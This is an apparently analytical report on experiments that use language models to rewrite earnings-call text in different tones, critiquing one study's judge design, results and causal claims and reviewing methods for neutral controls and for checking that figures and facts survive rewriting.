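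This single question tests both whether a version is accurate and whether its tone has changed. A version should get a "No" if it contains a wrong number or if its tone has hardly changed, so an experimenter can't tell from a "No" alone whether Llama introduced an error or barely changed the tone. Rejecting the versions whose tone hardly changed also makes the average effect look larger, because only the clearest changes remain. To measure what an instruction typically does, an experimenter would have to keep those versions too.

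The question also leaves out facts that contain no number, which is a serious gap in this experiment. If Matera blanked out the numerals in the rewritten calls as in the originals, a wrong profit figure would have almost no effect on the embedding, whereas an invented customer or a new claim of success would affect it directly. The judge's question is therefore strictest about the errors that matter least to the prediction. In the main text, Matera describes a broader check, in which the judge scores both versions for qualities such as confidence and flags false insertions, but the instruction in the appendix includes neither task.

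The main text and the appendix also give different rules for discarding versions. According to the main text, Matera discarded every version that did not receive the judge's top answer, but according to the appendix, Matera discarded only those that received a "No" and used Llama to produce replacements. Suppose the judge gives the top answer to 70 of 100 versions, an uncertain answer to 20 and a "No" to 10. The main text's rule would leave 70 versions, while the appendix's rule would leave 90, including the 20 uncertain ones, and add up to 10 replacements. Matera reports neither the share of versions that failed nor any human check of the judge's answers, so a reader cannot tell how much the choice of rule matters.

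Matera defends using the same model as writer and judge on the grounds that both then represent language in the same way. But if Llama treats "may arrive" and "will arrive" as equivalent when it writes, it is likely to do so again when it judges. A judge from a different family of models would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the writer.

### From two predictions to one effect

Once a version has passed the judge, the calculation is simple. Let *C* stand for the company's accounting and market figures, and let *M* be the trained model. Then

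predicted treatment effect = *M*(*C*, rewritten text) − *M*(*C*, original text).

If the model predicts an expected change of 340 basis points from the original remarks and 375 from the optimistic version, the predicted treatment effect is 35 basis points. Matera averages this difference over the calls, separately for a model that predicts analysts' expectations and one that predicts realised earnings. The table gives the averages and the gap between them, in basis points of the share price.

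| Direction | Effect on predicted forecast | Effect on predicted realised earnings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +34.88 | +25.76 | +9.12 |
| Confidence | +6.09 | +25.76 | −19.67 |
| Uncertainty | −9.22 | −41.09 | +31.87 |
| Guidance | +10.84 | +19.43 | −8.59 |
| Global focus | +10.84 | −19.43 | +30.27 |

A positive gap means the language is associated with forecasts that are too high. Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism and to talk of the wider economy, and underreact to uncertainty. Swedroe adds, by the same reasoning, that they underreact to confidence and guidance. Neither discusses an effect for jargon.

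Confidence and optimism are both forms of positive tone, but they lead to opposite conclusions. If an experiment had combined them in one "positive" version, the two gaps would have partly cancelled out, and analysts' response to positive tone might have looked about right.

### Repeated values and a changed sign

The ten effects in the results include three pairs of the same size. Sentiment and confidence both have an effect of 25.76 on predicted realised earnings. Guidance and global focus both have an effect of 10.84 on predicted forecasts, and their effects on predicted realised earnings are both 19.43 in size but opposite in sign. Uncertainty is the only direction without a matching value. Averages over thousands of calls should almost never agree to a hundredth of a basis point, let alone three times among ten values, even though decision trees predict in steps and can easily give two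 versions of a single call the same prediction. An error in copying or plotting is a more likely explanation, though the published results do not settle it.

Matera's description of the results does not fit the values either. Matera describes sentiment and confidence as having effects of similar size on forecasts and on realised earnings, although for confidence one value is four times the other. Matera also describes global focus as having a moderate positive effect, although its effect on predicted realised earnings is −19.43. The sign is crucial because analysts' forecasts rise by 10.84 with global focus. The negative value means that they respond in the wrong direction, whereas +19.43 would mean that they respond too weakly.

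The other accounts of the study support the minus sign. Swedroe, who dates the study to December 2025, gives −19 basis points and calls global focus "negatively predictive". Matera still says in the May 2026 abstract that analysts place too much weight on language about the wider economy. The positive description is probably a slip, but the values need checking against the underlying predictions before anyone relies on them.

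### How large the effects are

If the values are right, the optimistic version raises the predicted forecast by about 14 cents for a $40 share, and the estimated overreaction is under 4 cents. That effect, 34.88 basis points, is about 9% of the standard deviation of one-year expected changes (377 basis points). A rewrite would therefore rarely turn a company analysts consider weak into one they consider strong.

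The standard deviation may be a poor basis for comparison. The median one-year expected change is 411 basis points, or $1.64 for a $40 share. If that company had just earned $2.00 a share, analysts would be expecting its earnings to grow 82% in a year, which is implausible for a typical company. The reported earnings may cover a shorter period than the forecast, such as a quarter. Such a mismatch would not distort the predicted treatment effects, because *E*₀ is the same in both predictions and cancels out, but it could change their size relative to the standard deviation.

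The shift of 34.88 basis points is large compared with what the words add to the model. Adding the words raised R-squared by 0.90 percentage points, and a separate component that explained 0.90% of the variation would have a standard deviation of about 36 basis points (√0.009 × 377 ≈ 36). Asking for more optimism therefore shifts the average prediction by about as much as all the extra information in a typical call. Either the optimistic versions are unusually optimistic, or the model is using their wording as a substitute for facts about the company that would normally come from the figures.

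### Whether a changed prediction is an analyst's response

The experiment shows how the trained model responds to new wording; no analyst read a rewritten call. Matera describes the result as a "quasi-causal effect" of language on analysts' perceptions. Swedroe leaves out "quasi" and tells investors that the method could isolate "the causal effect of language".

A model can make accurate predictions for the data it was trained on and still be wrong about the effect of a change. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a well-known medical example, in which a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The hospital had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Adding asthma to a patient's record would therefore lower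 the predicted risk without making the patient any safer.

Zhao and Hastie explain when such a change does have a causal meaning. The model must predict well, and the researcher must know enough about the causes to draw them as a diagram. The inputs that stay fixed must also meet Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that they account for every common cause of the changed input and the outcome, and that none of them be a consequence of the changed input.

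The first part is difficult to test in market studies because news affects both managers' tone and the outcome. Matera's 446 inputs cover far more than the thirteen measures behind Huang and colleagues' estimates of abnormal tone, but they omit some of the most important news in the call itself. If managers forecast 15% profit growth, analysts will use that figure, but masking removes it from the text and the company's past accounts do not contain it. Managers announcing good guidance are also likely to sound pleased, so the model can learn to use their cheerful words as a proxy for the missing figure. Although masking solves the problem it was meant to solve, it makes the effects of tone and news harder to separate.

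The share price may violate the other half of the criterion. One of the fixed inputs is the abnormal return at the date of the call. If it includes the market's reaction to the call, it is partly a consequence of tone. An optimistic call might raise the share price, which might lead analysts to raise their forecasts. The simulation changes the wording but not the price reaction, so it misses this part of the effect. Using only returns from before the call could avoid the problem.

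The gap between a model's response and a human one also arises outside finance. *RATE* (2024) uses rewritten answers to find out which qualities of a text affect a reward model, a program whose scores are used to train a language model. Comparing rewrites avoided a substantial bias in simpler comparisons, but the method measures only the effect on the reward model, not on the language model trained with it. Matera's analysts are one step further removed, because the experiment tests a predictive model and the analysts appear only through the past forecasts in its training data.

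### Overreaction compared with what

The effects on realised earnings must be interpreted differently, because rewriting the transcript of a past call cannot change what the company went on to earn. The value of +25.76 for sentiment means that, in the training data, calls with such wording tended to come before higher earnings. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, a teacher can estimate from a student's grade how many hours the student worked, but raising the grade would not increase those hours.

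Matera's measure of overreaction therefore compares the wording's statistical association with forecasts to its association with later earnings. This is sensible for real calls, because managers' optimism often reflects knowledge of the business. If analysts used the wording perfectly, the two associations would be equal and the wording would not predict forecast errors. Consistent with Matera's result for sentiment, Chen, Montone and colleagues (2026) find in *Narrative Forecasts* that managers' sentiment on real calls predicts how analysts revise their forecasts, and that revisions driven by sentiment lead to systematic errors.

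When a language model adds tone on request, the company's earnings stay the same, so the correct change in analysts' forecasts is zero. If analysts did raise their forecasts by 34.88 basis points in response, the whole increase would be a mistake, not just the 9.12 basis points that exceed the association with earnings. For confidence, the conclusion reverses. A response of +6.09 to real calls is too weak, because confident managers tend to report higher earnings later, but any response to confidence that an AI model has added is too strong. Likewise, a response of −9.22 to caution is too weak when the risk is real but excessive when the risk exists only in the wording.

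The formula for squared error from the start of this report gives a rough idea of the damage. The average one-year expected change is 345 basis points and the average realised change is 265, so forecasts were already about 80 basis points too high. Adding 34.88 to all of them would raise the average squared error by

34.88² + 2 × 34.88 × 80 ≈ 6,800

squared basis points. The analysts' average squared error is about 111,600 on the same scale, so the increase is about 6%. Cautious wording that lowered every forecast by 9.22 would reduce the error by just over 1%, because it would offset some of the analysts' existing optimism. These are only illustrations. They assume that every analyst responds exactly as the model predicts, and they combine averages from slightly different samples. Still, they answer the question of whether tone misleads more directly than a comparison with an effect on earnings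 that cannot happen.

### Rewritten calls unlike any real call

A model's predictions are most reliable for cases like those in its training data. Managers usually sound happier when business is good, so the training data contain few calls in which managers sound very positive while profits are collapsing. The experiment creates many such combinations because it changes the wording and leaves the figures unchanged.

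Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why this is dangerous. They study methods that change one input of a trained model and hold the others fixed. When inputs are related, these methods produce cases that never occur. For example, a researcher who shuffles pregnancy status among patients to test its importance in a medical model will ask for predictions about pregnant men. The model still returns a number, but it depends on how the model happens to extrapolate where it has no data.

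In one of their simulations, the outcome depended on only one of two closely correlated inputs. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 cases. Where there were plenty of data, its predictions followed the true relationship. Where there were none, the predictions also varied with the irrelevant input, because each tree could only predict the average of the nearest group of real cases. In a larger simulation with ten inputs, random forests and neural networks both ranked two correlated inputs above others with the same true effect, while linear models ranked them correctly.

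Matera's model also consists of trees, so it has to use averages from other cases in the same way. This can exaggerate an effect if the trees group a struggling company with thriving ones because of an optimistic rewrite. It can also hide an effect, because once a value in the embedding passes the last dividing line in a tree, moving it further doesn't change that tree's prediction. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the warning about unreliable explanations and proposes ways to keep altered data close to the original distribution.

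Matera provides some evidence of how far the rewritten calls moved. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, the versions form distinct clusters near the extremes. Matera takes this as a sign that the rewriting worked, and it does show that the six instructions produced different kinds of text. But we would also expect clusters at the extremes if many versions lay outside the range of real calls. The maps can't establish whether they do, because they preserve distances between texts only approximately.

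The results for disagreement also call for caution. Versions that emphasise uncertainty raise predicted disagreement among analysts the most, which makes sense because vague risks are open to interpretation. But confident and optimistic versions also raise it, by less. Matera suggests that positive language also allows several readings. Alternatively, any text from Llama may raise the prediction, whatever its tone, because it differs from how managers' own teams write. The study has no neutral rewrite that could separate these explanations.

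Unusual combinations matter even more for a result that Matera presented in May 2026. The latest earnings surprise influences the prediction more in the optimistic versions and less in the versions that stress risk. Matera concludes that presentation affects which information analysts attend to. The model could also have learned that surprises last longer at companies whose managers sound optimistic, in which case analysts would be right to give those surprises more weight. The result also depends on pairings such as a large earnings shortfall with a cheerful call, which are the rarest in the training data.

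An experimenter can test for this problem without recruiting any analysts. For each rewritten call, the experimenter would find the most similar real calls in the training data from companies with similar accounts, and measure how much they differ from the rewritten one. The experimenter would then recalculate the average effects without the rewritten calls that differ most from real ones. If the effect of optimism stayed near 35 basis points, it would be less likely to come from the way trees fill gaps in the data. If it shrank towards zero, the original average would be weak evidence of how analysts respond to calls that managers might actually give.

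## Producing versions that differ only in tone

An experimenter can make a disclosure more optimistic only by changing its words, and new words usually change more than the tone. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a feature such as optimism a latent treatment. Their theory explains why a randomised experiment on rewritten text can still produce a wrong result, and it is relevant to most of the practical choices in producing the versions.

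### Why random assignment is not enough

Fong and Grimmer illustrate the problem with invented figures for political advertising. In their example, negativity lowers turnout by 8 percentage points on average, but negative advertisements also differ from others in how often they discuss policy, which affects turnout too. Researchers who randomly assign voters to see negative or other advertisements will find a fall of 10.7 points, however many voters take part, because random assignment makes the groups of voters similar but doesn't remove the other differences between the advertisements.

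The simple comparison is right if the texts' other features are equally common in both sets or have no effect on the outcome. The second condition is implausible for disclosures, since readers may also respond to features such as readability. An experimenter therefore has to make the versions alike in everything except tone, or at least measure how they differ.

Few studies produce versions that differ only in tone. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments from two leading political science journals. Among the 29 survey experiments, 66% risked confounding the intended treatment with another feature of the text, and 97% used a single text for each condition, so the effect may also depend on peculiarities of that text.

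Using many texts per condition reduces both risks and lets researchers answer objections afterwards. For an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, Fong and Grimmer wrote 100 versions of a statement about an earlier US commitment. The statement raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Many of the texts mentioned dates around 1990, which might have influenced readers by themselves. Because other texts did not mention such dates, the researchers could adjust for them, and the effect fell only to 4.7 points. With one text per condition, they would have had to run the experiment again to answer this objection.

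### From the excerpt to the number of versions

A model trained on complete prepared remarks, such as Matera's, has to be given rewrites of complete remarks. For human readers, an excerpt of a few hundred words is more practical, and an experimenter can check it line by line. The excerpt has to include the caveats that qualify its claims, or even the original wording will mislead readers. Prepared remarks and press releases are easier to rewrite than answers to analysts, because a reworded answer must still fit the question.

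**Unit of rewriting.** Rewriting one sentence at a time preserves the order of the points and makes each change easy to compare with the original. But the model then lacks the surrounding context and may add the same flourish to every sentence. Rewriting the whole text at once gives smoother prose, but the model can move, merge or drop points. Matera compromises by rewriting one paragraph at a time. Another compromise is to give the model the whole document and ask for one numbered sentence back for each original sentence.

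An experimenter can also require certain sentences to stay unchanged. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gave Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, 80 short passages to rewrite, each with one sentence that had to stay word for word. All 80 rewrites passed an automatic check that this sentence was unchanged.

An experiment that uses only optimistic rewrites can't show how readers respond to caution, and they may well respond more strongly to one than to the other. Matera's results suggest that confidence and optimism also need separate versions.

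A strong change in tone is easier to detect but less like anything managers would say. In the press releases that Huang and colleagues studied, one standard deviation of abnormal tone was about seven net positive words per thousand, or about two in a 300-word excerpt. Tone varies more across short excerpts than across whole releases, but a model asked for optimism without any limit could easily add ten net positive words to an excerpt. A safer design produces versions at two or three strengths and compares their tone scores with those of real disclosures.

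Strong changes can also make the text less coherent. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, altered a chosen feature of the text by adjusting a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. In Gemma 2, the text scored 2.41 out of 3 for coherence when they adjusted the layer where the feature responded best, compared with 2.59 when they adjusted an earlier layer where it responded much less.

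Models do not always stay within a length limit. Kaliutau asked for rewrites within 15% of the original length. The median rewrite was 99.1% as long as its original, but 16 of the 80 missed the limit. The most important match in length is between the versions being compared. If the optimistic and neutral versions are both 10% longer than the original, length cannot explain a difference between them.

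A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. At zero, repeating a request gives nearly the same text each time, while higher settings give more varied text. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for psychologists, recommends reporting the temperature and the exact prompt, and using fully open models where possible because companies withdraw or replace commercial ones. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that a company may update a model without notice during a study. An experimenter who produced the neutral versions one month and the optimistic ones the next could mistake a difference between models for an effect of tone. Producing all versions of each document together avoids this.

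**Number of versions.** Suppose an experimenter takes *n* original documents and makes *k* versions of each in a given tone. Leaving aside differences among readers, the variance of the estimated average effect is

σ_d² / *n* + σ_v² / (*nk*),

where σ_d measures how much the effect varies from document to document and σ_v how much it varies between versions of the same document. If the budget allows 200 rewrites, the second term is the same however the experimenter divides them, but the first falls as the number of documents rises. With both standard deviations at 10 units, 200 documents with one version each give a standard error of 1.0, while 20 documents with ten versions each give about 2.3. Making a second version for some of the documents is still worthwhile, because it shows how much of the result depends on the model's chance choice of words. A laboratory study that can use only one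 or two documents needs many versions of each.

A rewriting instruction rarely works at the first attempt, so experimenters usually inspect the output and revise the prompt. If they can see the outcome, they may keep revising until forecasts happen to move. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami et al., 2022) describes the same risk for the codebook function, the rule that assigns each text a value such as "optimistic" or "not optimistic". It recommends splitting the documents, by default into halves. Researchers develop the rule on one half and use the other half once, to estimate the effect. Experimenters can split documents the same way when developing a rewriting prompt.

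### The effect of being rewritten

Even with a careful prompt, a model asked to make a text more optimistic also makes it more fluent, replaces unusual words and rearranges sentences. A neutral rewrite is meant to remove this confound.

Suppose readers of the original disclosures forecast 100 units on average. The forecast rises to 112 for the optimistic rewrites, but it also rises to 107 for neutral rewrites. Of the 12-unit increase, 7 units come from being rewritten and only 5 from tone. If cautious rewrites lead to a forecast of 101, the possible comparisons are:

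| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rewrite minus original | 12 | Optimism and rewriting |
| Neutral rewrite minus original | 7 | Rewriting |
| Optimistic minus neutral rewrite | 5 | Optimism |
| Neutral minus cautious rewrite | 6 | Caution |
| Optimistic minus cautious rewrite | 11 | Optimism and caution |

Without the neutral rewrite, the experimenter would also conclude that a cautious tone raises forecasts by one unit, when it actually lowers them by six. The full 12-unit difference is still useful for knowing what happens when a company has a model make its report sound more positive, but it isn't evidence that investors respond to tone.

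Rewriting with a language model can change a text substantially. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models shifted the essays' embeddings much further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction, to a region that contained no human essays. Emotional language, both positive and negative, roughly doubled across the revisions. The prompts included an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led to some of the changes. A company's disclosure would come without such feedback, so the shift might be smaller.

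A rewrite can change how software evaluates a text, even when the instruction is to preserve meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested ordinary requests, such as correcting grammar or improving flow, and found that the resulting rewrites changed the predictions of systems that check claims against evidence.

Studies that lack the right control can't show how large the effect of rewriting is. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) produced positive, negative and neutral versions of news articles. A detector built on Llama 3.1 had an accuracy score (F1) of 72.7 on the original articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, 68.9 on the negative versions, 64.2 on the positive ones and 59.3 on the neutral ones. The researchers conclude that detectors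 tend to take a neutral tone as a sign of genuine news. This is plausible, since a model had rewritten all three versions and the scores still differed. But some of the fall from 72.7 may come from rewriting alone.

The control in a study of disclosures should keep the original's tone. Most earnings calls already sound positive, so asking a model for neutral sentiment would make them less positive.

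### Removing the rewriting effect

The most direct remedy is a neutral rewrite, produced with the same model, settings, length limit and unit of rewriting as the optimistic version, but with an instruction to keep the tone instead of making it optimistic. Subtracting the neutral result from the optimistic one isolates the effect of tone if the model makes the same incidental changes in both cases. But the model may change less when it has no tone to add. If the optimistic rewrite replaces 60% of the words and the neutral one only 20%, the 7 units in the example probably understate the effect of rewriting.

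The neutral rewrite can also change the tone, as some of Tabatabaei's AI-written press releases did. If the neutral versions are slightly more optimistic than the originals, tone accounts for some of the 7 units, and the comparison understates the effect of the optimistic version's tone relative to the original's.

Comparing optimistic rewrites with cautious ones avoids using the original text. Both versions come from requests for a large change of tone, so their incidental changes are more likely to match, and the larger contrast is easier to detect. But the resulting 11-unit difference would look the same whether readers responded to both tones or only to caution. A neutral rewrite is needed to tell these cases apart.

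A third remedy is to rewrite twice, as David Reber, Victor Veitch and co-authors propose in *RATE*. Starting from an optimistic original, the model first produces a cautious version, and then rewrites that version to make it optimistic again. The estimate is

*M*(cautious version made optimistic again) − *M*(cautious version),

where *M* is the outcome, such as a predicted forecast. For a cautious original, the order is reversed. The original itself never enters the comparison, so a flaw that the model repairs on the first pass cannot affect the result.

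The researchers tested this on film reviews by measuring whether starting with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives a review. The effect should be zero. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the error from comparing originals with rewrites grew as the researchers added more typing errors, while the effect measured between the two rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

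One of the method's two assumptions is that the incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for disclosures, since a model might drop caveats to sound optimistic and invent risks to sound cautious. Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten for each tone. The expert found altered facts in three of the ten negative versions and none of the neutral ones. The samples are tiny, but most of the errors were quotations that the model had changed to make them negative, and two passes would not cancel such errors.

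The other assumption is that tone and the incidental changes have separate effects that add up. Tan, Wang and Zhou's results contradict this for human readers, because positive language changed their judgments only when the text was hard to read. If rewriting makes every version easy to read, double rewriting would correctly show no effect of tone among the rewritten texts, even though tone could have a substantial effect in the original, less readable report.

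A second pass may also leave its own marks. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested this by having the model neutralise articles it had already neutralised. The detector's score changed by no more than 2 points, which suggests that a second pass does much less than the first. For most experiments on disclosures, a neutral rewrite with versions in both directions is the better basic design, because it shows the size of the rewriting effect instead of only removing it. Double rewriting is most useful where the originals are untidy, as transcripts of speech often are.

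### Adjusting for the differences that remain

Researchers have recently tried to remove the remaining differences statistically. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that producing texts with a language model does not by itself prevent confounding. A model learns which words and ideas occur together, so a request for one may bring in the others. Asking for optimism, for example, could also add talk of growth, because the two go together in real disclosures.

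One way to correct for differences other than tone is to compare optimistic and neutral versions that have similar embeddings. This is difficult because a good embedding also records tone, so it will separate the two groups perfectly and leave no similar pairs. A cruder embedding leaves more pairs to compare but misses some of the other differences. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. Feldman and colleagues first subtract from the embedding whatever the strength of the target feature can predict, then adjust for the rest. In simulations with known effects, this was markedly more accurate than adjusting for the full embedding.

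Imai and Nakamura instead use the internal numbers from which an open model generates each text. They train a neural network on these numbers to summarise the features, other than the treatment, that affect the outcome. The method also works for existing documents. As they explain in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), the researcher can ask the model to repeat a text word for word and record the numbers as it does so.

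All of this depends on an assumption that Imai and Nakamura call separability, which means that the treatment can be changed without changing the other features. Whether this holds for tone depends partly on how tone is defined. Confident managers hedge less, so an experimenter who adjusts for the number of hedges will remove part of the confidence. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are part of the treatment or follow from it. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) have the researcher state which content must stay fixed, and their method searches the rest for the feature of style that most affects the outcome. For a disclosure, the fixed part would include every claim and caveat, while words such as "pleased" could change.

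### How well current models hold content fixed

Models can follow a narrow instruction exactly and still change the meaning of the surrounding text. Kaliutau told Gemma 4 to leave one sentence in each passage unchanged and to reword the others while keeping all their facts and qualifications. A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20. None of these was a confirmed error, but the rate is high for passages of at most 262 words.

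Lighter editing does not remove the risk. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and changed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In a disclosure, dropping a word like "perhaps" could turn a possibility into a forecast.

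Preserving content and changing style also conflict. In *HyperStyler* (2026), human raters judged how well several systems imitated a particular author's style. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the older Llama 3.1 for preserving content (1.17 against 1.07) but lower for matching the style (0.47 against 0.59). A version that preserves the facts perfectly may therefore differ little from the original.

Automatic scores are not enough to show whether a rewrite kept the original content. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that measures of content preservation also react to changes of style. Human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. None of these studies used company disclosures, and several used small models, so an experimenter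 has to measure the error rate for their own model and documents.

### Checking that the tone changed

A manipulation check tests whether the versions differ in tone as intended. Word lists are easy to apply, and anyone can see why a text received its score. Trained classifiers such as FinBERT can catch qualifiers that word lists miss, but the reasons for their scores are harder to see. Human ratings matter most if the outcome is a human judgment. The raters should not know which version they are reading, and they should be different people from the participants, since a question about tone could alert participants to the purpose of the study. Asking raters both how optimistic the managers sound and how well they think the company is doing helps show whether the rewrite also changed how good the news seems.

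Experimenters should not use the same tool to check that the tone changed and to measure the effect of that change. Suppose a classifier wrongly counts "robust" as praise even in "robust competition". If the experimenter keeps only the rewrites that this classifier scores as more optimistic, many of them will contain such phrases. A forecasting model that uses the same classifier will then predict higher earnings, and the experiment will appear to show an effect of optimism that no human reader would notice. If the outcome model uses inputs from FinBERT, experimenters should check the tone with a word list and human raters.

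When researchers check the texts also matters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends expert review of the materials, followed by a pilot test and a further test on the target population before the main study. But a pilot provides little evidence about texts that a model generates later. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a model wrote explanations during the experiment, so the researchers audited the texts that participants had seen. They compared length, number of sentences and complexity across conditions, had an LLM judge check each text, and relabelled a sample by hand without knowing the conditions or the judge's answers. Studies of disclosures should also compare readability across conditions.

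The ratings can also put the effect on a common scale. If optimistic versions raise forecasts by 5 units more than neutral ones, and raters place them 2 points higher on a seven-point scale of optimism, the effect is 2.5 units per point. Imai and Nakamura develop a more general form of this calculation for treatments that readers perceive differently. The calculation is valid only if the versions affect forecasts solely through perceived optimism, so a version that drops a caveat or invents a success would distort the result.

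## Checking that figures and facts are unchanged

An experimenter can compare a rewritten disclosure with its original in four steps, checking the figures, what each figure refers to, the individual claims, and finally the certainty, causes and emphasis of those claims. The early steps are easy and reliable but miss most of the serious errors, while the later ones catch more and need more human judgment. Models still make enough mistakes to justify these checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from October on which the latest models from four leading AI companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, even though they only had to summarise a document they were given.

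### Matching the figures

A simple program can list every number in both texts, with its unit, sign and period, and report any that differ. It should count repeats, so that a figure appearing twice in the original must appear twice in the rewrite. For the neutral version of the invented passage about postponed orders, the list contains revenue of $480 million, a change of −4% from a year ago, two customers and the second half of the year.

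A check that compares only digits can miss a changed sign, because prose usually expresses the sign in a word, as in "up 4%" and "down 4%". *NumTrace* (2026), which audits the numbers in AI-written financial analysis, does not compare signs with the source, because filings print cash outflows as negative numbers while an analyst may write that something "fell by" a positive amount. A rewriting experiment does need to compare signs, so its checking program has to record the direction along with each number. The program also has to recognise numbers expressed in words, such as "doubled" or "a third".

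General fact-checkers have to allow for rounding. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often marked claims false for any rounding until the researchers changed its instructions. Hobbs and Hinson's system includes a rule that compares numbers, and 107 of the 136 claims it rejected were supported. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling the rewriting model to copy every figure exactly and rejecting any version that changes one. This rightly rules out replacing "$479.6 million" with "about $480 million", which is less precise.

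A program is also better than a language model at this step. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a model that checks AI-written answers against company filings. It caught 90.2% of unsupported claims overall, but only 71.4% when the wrong value was within 5% of the right one. A program that compares digits will detect a change from 4.1% to 4.2%. *NumPert* (2025) also finds that language models are prone to error when checking claims whose numbers researchers have altered, for example by approximating them or turning them into ranges.

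### Matching what each figure refers to

"Sales rose 6% in Europe and 2% in Asia" and "Sales rose 2% in Europe and 6% in Asia" contain the same figures but state different facts. *NumTrace* therefore distinguishes a number's value from its binding, which is what the number refers to. In one example, an AI agent correctly copied a holding of 256 shares from a filing but attributed it to the whole Point72 group instead of the single member that the shares belonged to.

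To check that each number still refers to the same thing, an experimenter can turn it into a short record in both versions and compare the records. In this invented example, the value is the same but two other fields differ.

| Field | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Company or division | Whole company | Whole company |
| Measure | Adjusted operating profit | Operating profit |
| Period | Third quarter | Third quarter |
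| Value | $62 million | $62 million |
| Change | +8% from a year ago | +8%, no basis given |

Changing "adjusted profit" to "profit" can make a statement false even if the figure stays the same, because adjusted profit leaves out certain costs. A check should therefore confirm that two figures describe the same thing before comparing them. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) follows this order when it looks for inconsistencies within a disclosure. It first finds mentions of the same fact, such as net assets at the end of a particular year, and then compares the numbers.

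*FinVerify* (2026) sorts 190 errors by AI financial agents into five types. In 76% of them, a value or field was missing from the cited source or inconsistent with it, and in another 17% the agent used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Errors of period, comparability and arithmetic made up the remaining 7%. A model that only rewords a text has less to look up and calculate, so its mix of errors will probably differ. But the framework counts a correct number with the wrong period as an error, and that rule applies equally to rewrites.

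The records can be wrong, because a person or language model has to interpret each sentence to fill them in. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a correct answer about the 2025 financial year that its system rejected after comparing it with figures for 2026. In another case, the system mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value. A mismatch is therefore a reason to reread the sentence before discarding the version. The check also doesn't cover sentences without figures, which make up much of an earnings call.

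### Comparing claims in both directions

The next step is to split both texts into single claims and check each claim against all of the other text. "Two large customers postponed orders" contains three claims: customers postponed orders, there were two such customers, and they were large. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "those orders may arrive" becomes "the postponed orders may arrive".

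Checking that the original supports every claim in the rewrite finds additions but not omissions. If a rewrite leaves out the fact that orders were postponed, for example, everything that remains still follows from the original. To find the omission, an experimenter has to check whether the rewrite supports every claim in the original. In their study of summaries, Lee and colleagues also labelled each fact as a headline, context or boilerplate. An experimenter can use these labels to treat a missing caveat as more serious than missing standard legal wording.

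Automatic checks that a rewrite preserves the original's facts rely on entailment. A text entails a claim if someone who accepts the text should also accept the claim. It contradicts the claim if they can't both be true, and it is neutral if it leaves the matter open. An entailment checker is a model trained on many pairs of texts with these three labels to estimate how likely each label is for a new pair. A factual-consistency checker compares a claim with a whole document and usually gives only two answers, supported or unsupported. Three labels are more informative for rewrites, because a contradiction suggests that the rewrite altered a claim, while a neutral result suggests that it added one.

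Readers' expertise can affect what they infer from a text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) say in *FinNLI* that a text describing a company with stable cash flow, a shrinking market share and rising costs entails that the company is likely facing increasing financial pressure, although the text never mentions pressure. Experimenters need a written rule for such cases, or one reviewer will count a mention of pressure in the AI's version as an addition and another will not.

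### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Magomere and colleagues tested checkers on sentences from annual reports, SEC filings and earnings calls. Two general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time on ordinary text but only 68% and 71% of the time on financial text. The best language model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 score of 78.6%.

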